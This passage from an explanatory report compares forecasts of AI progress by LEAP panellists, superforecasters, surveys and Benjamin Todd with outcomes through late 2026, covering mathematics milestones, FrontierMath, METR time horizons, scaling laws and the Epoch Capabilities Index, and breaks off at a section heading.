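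LEAP's forecast for AGI is about fifteen years later than the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. LEAP's definition should be easier to meet in most respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. But HLMI only has to be feasible, whereas LEAP's system has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree that it qualifies. The two projects also combine answers differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects real disagreement. Within LEAP, where everyone answered the same question, superforecasters and experts gave dates only three years apart, so a proven forecasting record made little difference to the AGI forecast on this panel.

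#### The questions resolved so far

Only a small part of LEAP's record can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025.

He had predicted that the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast. AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI could also already complete tasks as long as most of the panel had expected by the end of the year.

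Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, but use may still have grown more slowly than the panel predicted. Murphy and colleagues note that they had shown the panel a starting figure of 2%, and that a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1% in November 2024. The panel had therefore predicted that use would double, but if the later estimate is right, it grew by only about 40%. The later estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

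### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd argues that nearly every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so to a lesser degree, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his count, the outcomes for three of his own LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the two forecasts that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred.

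His comparison is useful, but he scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss. He also has something to gain from the conclusion. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that AI progressed even faster than he expected helps him answer them. However, he admits several bad misses and says his revenue forecast may prove too high.

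Anyone who checks a set of forecasts before their deadlines will also find more that were too slow than too fast, even if the errors are balanced. If AI passes a score in October that someone predicted for December, the forecast is already known to be too slow, but a forecast that was too fast can't be proved wrong until December. This affects Todd's examples from programming and revenue, although the programming score was so far above his forecast that waiting couldn't have changed the result. It doesn't affect the AI Digest results, because those forecasts were all scored at the end of the forecast year.

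Revenue gives the most consistent evidence for his view, because groups with very different expectations of AI all guessed too low.

| Forecaster | Forecast of annualised revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
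| LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | Not yet known |

Forecasters have been right so far about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI therefore applies to what AI can do and what companies earn from it, but not yet to its effects on the wider economy.

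### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. They did well by starting from a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and adjusting it slightly for each case. This works for coups, elections and treaties because dramatic change is usually less likely than people would expect from the news.

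Astral Codex Ten suggests that reasoning from a big idea, a method that usually fails, may work better for AI than starting from base rates. The big idea is that AI keeps improving as companies use more computation. A forecaster who starts from the base rate for sudden breakthroughs will expect few of them, and will be wrong if a steady underlying process keeps producing them.

Benchmark scores also make fast progress look slow at first. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 5% to 10% in a year. Someone who expects another five points each year will predict 20% after two more years, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 40%. The lower forecast looks more reasonable, but one year's data can't show which is right. Doubling has to stop before the score reaches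 100%, which is one reason forecasters can also overshoot, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

Superforecasters may also have known less about recent research. In the first stage of the XPT, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Around the same time, Google's model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%, and the experts may have heard about it sooner. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but their final answers still gave the eventual result only a 9.3% chance, so missing news explains only some of their error.

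The forecasters' method may also be sound, and they may have been unlucky. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting specialists see no special problem with forecasting AI. Progress on different AI tasks tends to speed up or slow down together, so a long list of misses may be a single miss counted many times. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens.

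This explanation is less convincing because the errors continued after 2022. People who made new forecasts in 2025 knew about the earlier surprises, and many still underestimated progress. But AI progress also seems to have sped up in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. There may have been two surprises, too few to establish that superforecasters always underestimate AI progress. Adding a fixed correction to their forecasts would be risky, because it would make them less accurate if progress slowed.

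Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP members rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means as important as credit cards and 8 means as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. Scores from before 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how superforecasters will do on AI.

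### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, though how close they are is disputed. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, without the discussion and updating that make superforecasters more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but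 the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or machine, had clearly beaten the market prices that came with some of the questions. In September 2026, however, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. AI systems' forecasting skill helps less with AI than with other subjects, because they have underestimated AI progress just as the best humans have. Specialists told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem, because the system then raises all its AI forecasts without working out what fast progress would imply.

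## Forecasts about mathematics compared with the results

Mathematics is the clearest test so far of forecasts about AI that outperforms people. Forecasters gave dates or probabilities for AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring highly on a benchmark of research-level problems, and solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI has now done all three, sooner than most forecasters expected.

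### The Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal there. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question (lower is better) are:

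- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

The worst possible score is 1. One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster's method is bad, but most of the forecasts that other groups made about harder mathematics two or three years later also underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. A computer can check the answers, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. In mid-2025 the best score was 19%. Murphy and colleagues asked the experts on their panel, LEAP, what the best score would be at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Each expert gave a median and a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the result.

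| End of | Median expert | Typical 50% range | Median member of the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23% to 41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% to 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52% to 93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The result for 2025 was just inside the experts' typical range. Over the next nine months the score more than doubled, and it passed the top of their range for 2030 more than four years early. The experts were forecasting the highest score reached by each date, so the results for 2027 and 2030 will be at least the current 94%, unless evidence emerges that the models had seen the problems in training.

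Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI passed 32% before 2026 began. He was nearly right about how high the score would go, but it rose much faster than he forecast.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

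In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within thirty years would mean about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, which is how long it took. In the same survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, was 2042. It seems odd to expect machines to be better than people at everything twelve years before they solve a famous problem. The two dates aren't strictly inconsistent, though, because people had solved only one of the seven problems in 24 years.

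LEAP's median expert was more optimistic in 2025, giving a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance and another quarter giving 10% or less.

#### Navier–Stokes

The first solution came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof answered an open question by showing that, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It describes a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster, while its total energy stays finite.

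OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, then passed the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

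In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. The problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the question. OpenAI proved the two that say a fluid can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force.

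#### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. He says he steered the work towards a situation resembling a simpler one he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he has not yet mastered the parts Claude worked out.

He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking it on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks.

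### How the Millennium forecasts will be scored

AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve such a problem, and OpenAI's agents have done so. LEAP's stricter question resolves "Yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Five specialists vote on whether the help was substantial, meaning original, important and probably impossible without AI. Alpöge's description of Claude's part suggests that the Riemann proof would pass this vote, but the question still resolves "No" without a report from Clay.

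Clay is slow to recognise solutions. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, its conditions include publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Unless Clay makes an earlier statement, LEAP's question for 2027 will resolve "No", even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026. For the 2030 question to resolve "Yes", a proof would have to be published by the end of 2028. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but this shouldn't affect the result, because the question requires a report of a solution, not a payment.

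The median expert's 10% for 2027 will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is "No" and a terrible 0.81 if it is "Yes", and the answer depends on an institute's procedures. The score of 0.81 better reflects what the experts expected of AI, though it is unfair to any who gave a low number because they foresaw the delay. The delay is a weaker excuse for the 20% they gave for 2030.

### Who expected it

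In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success with unsolved problems. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but this is only weak evidence that his reasoning was sound, because so many public figures make predictions about AI that some will be right by luck.

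The reasons that LEAP's members wrote down are easier to judge, and at least two of those reasons fit what happened. One member who expected high FrontierMath scores argued that mathematics suits language models because it can be written as text and its answers can usually be verified, so companies can reward a model in training for correct answers. Another argued that companies would keep working on mathematics because it is useful in many kinds of research.

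One mathematician was "deeply skeptical" that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that it requires a creativity that does not come from patterns in language. Other sceptics thought there were too few detailed human proofs to train on, or that companies had little interest in mathematics. These concerns were reasonable in 2025, but AI solved the problems anyway.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

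Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He now calls this "woefully off" and says he had expected a gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. Many mathematicians believed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need a new insight. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March 2026 interview in which Terence Tao of UCLA said that a proof would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

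Tao may well have been right, since Alpöge describes the proof as bringing together ideas from across number theory. The forecasters wrongly assumed that finding such connections would remain much harder for AI than solving set problems. Some famous problems also seem to have needed less novelty than people thought. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician interviewed in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, said that this proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis was very different.

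Forecasters also tended to assume that what is hard for people is equally hard for machines. FrontierMath's results were early evidence against this. In March 2025 the model o3-mini solved 15.6% of the easiest problems, which are at the level of a strong undergraduate, 6.8% of those that need serious graduate training, and 5.8% of those that need a specialist in the field. The last two rates differ by only one percentage point, although a person takes years to get from graduate student to specialist. AI can also work in ways that people can't. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes.

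Some LEAP members also misread early results. When the best FrontierMath score was 19%, they thought the fastest progress was already over. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest near the middle, so 19% was more likely to be near the start of the steep part than the end.

A failed attempt can be as misleading as a low score. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. This may have been true of the mathematics, because Alpöge dates the first step of the eventual proof to October. But the AI systems were improving quickly, and the proof arrived three months later.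 A forecaster in August would have done better to ask how much more the next few models would be able to do.

### The accurate forecast for 2025

One group did forecast FrontierMath well. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey, conducted around the start of 2025, expected a score of 40% at the end of the year, and Epoch AI reports a result of 40.7%.

The respondents had several advantages. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and most of them already expected AI to advance quickly. Some were experienced forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey overall. They had also just seen what a new kind of model could do. The best score listed in the survey was initially 2%, but OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised it to 24%. The best score then rose by about 17 points, and the respondents had predicted a rise of 16.

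Yet LEAP's experts forecast the same score about six months later, with less time for surprises, and their median was only 31%. The different starting figures may explain much of the gap. LEAP told its members that the best score was 19%, the highest that Epoch AI itself had measured by April 2025, so AI Digest's starting figure of 24% must have come from a different test. Both groups expected moderate gains, 12 points for LEAP and 16 for AI Digest, but AI Digest's respondents started from a higher score. Measured from 19%, the real gain was about 22 points, more than either group predicted, so the forecast of 40% was probably partly lucky.

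The method that worked for 2025 would have given much too low a forecast for 2026. Adding another 17 points to 40.7% gives about 57% for the end of that year, but AI had reached 94% by September.

### Fields without automatic checks

Lean makes mathematics unusually easy for AI because it checks proofs automatically. A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes the check, and that one is still a proof. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the same systems could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

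Automatic checking helps explain why AI improved so quickly at mathematics, but it isn't a reliable guide to which forecasts will be too low. AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where tests automatically check software repairs. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, even though no program can check whether a product is worth paying for.

In other fields, results can be checked, but checking takes years. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that a new drug takes an average of 10.5 years to go from its first human trials to approval. Even if AI found promising molecules as quickly as it now finds proofs, most of that wait would remain. A forecaster who moves up the date for AI-designed medicines because of the Riemann proof should therefore shorten only the time before trials begin, unless there is reason to expect faster trials too.

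Experts may also disagree about what counts as success. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people understanding, and that AI's proofs have not done so. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof still takes thirteen steps on trust from the Lean version. This objection doesn't change the forecasting result, because the questions required only a solution, and the computer checks establish that the hypothesis is true. It would matter much more in history or philosophy, where an answer that nobody understands is of little use.

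LEAP's "rapid" scenario for 2030 includes abilities of this kind, such as writing a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. No program can check during training whether a model has written such a novel, so success in mathematics is only weak evidence that AI will soon write one.

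## Extrapolating measured trends in capability

Adding last year's gain to last year's score produced a forecast for FrontierMath in 2026 that was far too low, but forecasters have better ways to extend a trend. They can extend trends in models' prediction error, their benchmark scores, the length of the tasks they can complete, or an index that combines many tests. The choice matters because progress that is smooth on one measure can look like a sudden jump on another.

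### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over the whole text. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can fit a formula to small models and use it to forecast larger ones. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

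L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A, B, α and β are constants that make the formula fit the measurements.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the parameters and data would take about a hundred times the computation and lower the loss to about 1.81.

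The formula's forecasts become less certain far from the data. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted it to measurements they had reconstructed from a chart in the original paper, they got 1.82 for E, so the two fits give different limits on how far loss can fall.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would reveal little about its abilities. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 14% to 16%, but we couldn't infer from that whether the model can repair a program. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model goes from very poor to perfect at predicting those tokens, its loss might fall by only 0.0005.

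OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted the pass rate on a set of programming problems, but found other abilities hard to predict. On a task that asked whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

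The formula also leaves out much of what companies now do to improve their models. It has no term for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, or for letting a model reason longer before it answers.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Forecasters can't predict such an ability by extending the smaller models' results, which are all close to zero. The paper collects dozens of examples. One is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, where accuracy stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, and then jumped.

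Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them more harshly.

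Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. Its chance of success is then its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A forecaster who sees only the first three results in the right-hand column might conclude that the task will stay out of reach for years, but one who also sees the left-hand column would expect the jump.

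Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right that a finer measurement can make progress more predictable. The jump is still real for people who use the model, since a program with one wrong line may not run. The calculation also depends on assumptions that are often false. If a model with 90% per-step accuracy notices and corrects half its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 95% and it completes the ten-step task 60% of the time, not 35%. For a task like finding a new research direction, nobody has a list of steps on which to base the calculation.

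### S-shaped score curves

Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Forecasters can often straighten this S-shaped curve by converting scores to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and taking the logarithm. Equal steps on this log-odds scale multiply the odds by the same number.

A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, from 1/49 to 1/24. Multiplying the odds for a 10% score, 1/9, by the same factor gives a score of about 18.5%. Todd's rule of thumb, which treats a rise from 10% to 20% as equivalent, is close enough for low scores. It fails for high scores because a score of 60% can't double, whereas the log-odds rule raises it to about 75%.

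If a model starts at 2% and improves by a step of this size every six months, its scores run 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60%, 75%, 86% and 93%. The underlying pace never changes, but the gain per step grows from two points to about eighteen and then shrinks to seven. Extending the first few scores in a straight line would give a forecast that is much too low, and extending the middle scores would give one that is too high.

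The method doesn't help when the pace of progress changes. On FrontierMath, repeating the 2025 gain in log-odds would have predicted a score of about 60% for the end of 2026. That is barely better than the 57% from a straight line, because the two methods give similar results in the middle of the curve.

Log-odds forecasts also usually assume that a perfect score is possible. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have faulty answers, a flawless system will score about 90%, and a forecast that scores will approach 100% will be wrong. Such a limit may be one reason scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled near 81% in 2025.

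### METR's time horizon

A score on one benchmark can't be converted directly into a score on another. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, gets round this by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
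2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is the same S-shape as before, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom:

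chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about twelve hours and β about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With a curve this flat, a model can sometimes do very long tasks but fail at some short ones.

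A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

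#### Error bars

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with the ranges that METR's method gives 95% confidence.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (range) | 80% horizon (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
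| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between December and February, the longest 50% horizon doubled, while the longest 80% horizon grew by only 6%. METR finds that the two follow very similar trends over the long run, but they can grow at quite different rates over a few months.

The ranges are wide mainly because there are few tasks, especially long ones. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) also tested how much the fitted curve affects the results. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's record. This happened because failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve and moving its 50% point toward longer tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, which makes more sense.

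Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR's note estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, so this noise probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One attempt at a correction cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

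#### The 2026 revisions

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had been timed with people, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The revision raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The trend became steeper because the horizons of newer models rose while those of older models fell.

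| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of starting year therefore matters more than the choice of tasks. Two people who extend the same chart by one year can get forecasts that differ almost fivefold.

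In March METR lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is partly a response to this problem. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AI systems did well on tasks that a program can check but were weaker on those that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

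#### Whether the doubling time is reliable

Errors in the horizons affect the doubling time less. If METR's testers all take twice as long as typical experts, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate stays the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested this by varying the human times in many ways. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. It couldn't test whether METR used stronger testers for harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate.

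*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 26 AI systems and finds a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

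The best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. The way METR measures difficulty could therefore account for some of the apparent speed-up in those years, but not for the growth since then.

### A forecast from April to December 2026

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Over eight months, the two doubling times that forecasters most often used give:

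- doubling every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8/7) = 3.3 hours
- doubling every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8/4) = 6 hours

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. All three are close to the seven-month trend, even though METR's data since 2023 already suggested a faster one. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, progress that the experts had expected to take most of the year.

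Part of the miss came from using the wrong starting date. The 1.5-hour record belonged to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the news site gentic.news. Google released that model in February, but METR didn't add it to its chart until 15 April. METR fits its trend to release dates, so a forecaster should have counted ten months to December, not eight. That gives 4.0 hours at the slower rate and 8.5 at the faster one.

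*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), published on 7 April, had already forecast the 50% horizon of Mythos. Mythos, the model that reached three hours, existed before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting a measurement of it.

The record was also uncertain, with a 95% range from 52 minutes to two hours and 39 minutes. Extending the slower trend ten months from each end of that range gives forecasts of 2.3 and 7.1 hours, which are further apart than the forecasts from the two doubling times.

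Todd did better with a forecast of six hours and a range of about five to nine. In October, he thought the forecast was on track. METR's chart showed no newer models at that time, so its measurements lagged behind the systems it was meant to cover.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, which would take about ten months at the slower rate. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would mean doubling only about once every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but nothing in the past trend suggests one.

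### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, so that a trend can continue after any single test is saturated. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

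A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. We can then compare two models even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The units are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't "twice as capable" as one with 80.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than it had in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

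By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores had grown by about 14 points a year since 2024. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 in November 2025, so the trend implied about 168 a year later, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to that with 169. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, six points above the trend and about five months ahead of it. Within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. Gemini 3 Pro's score had an error range of about seven points, so a six-point lead from one model would be weak evidence of faster growth. Chance is a less likely explanation when two companies reach the same level, although both scores rely on many of the same benchmarks.

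#### Predicting one measure from another

Forecasters also use the index to predict time horizons before METR measures them. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 4.3 months, which agrees with the faster of METR's trends.

The relationship is less useful for predicting any one model's horizon. In December 2025 Epoch AI used the index to predict a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, as Aigazine reported. METR's values are 4.9 and 5.9 hours. The fitted line accounted for 92% of the variation in past results, but those results run from seconds to hours, so a line can fit them closely and still be wrong by a factor of two for a single model.

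Donahue used a similar method, with an even closer fit, to predict a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. METR's measurements become unreliable at exactly that length, so the result can't show whether he was right.

### When a change of slope becomes visible

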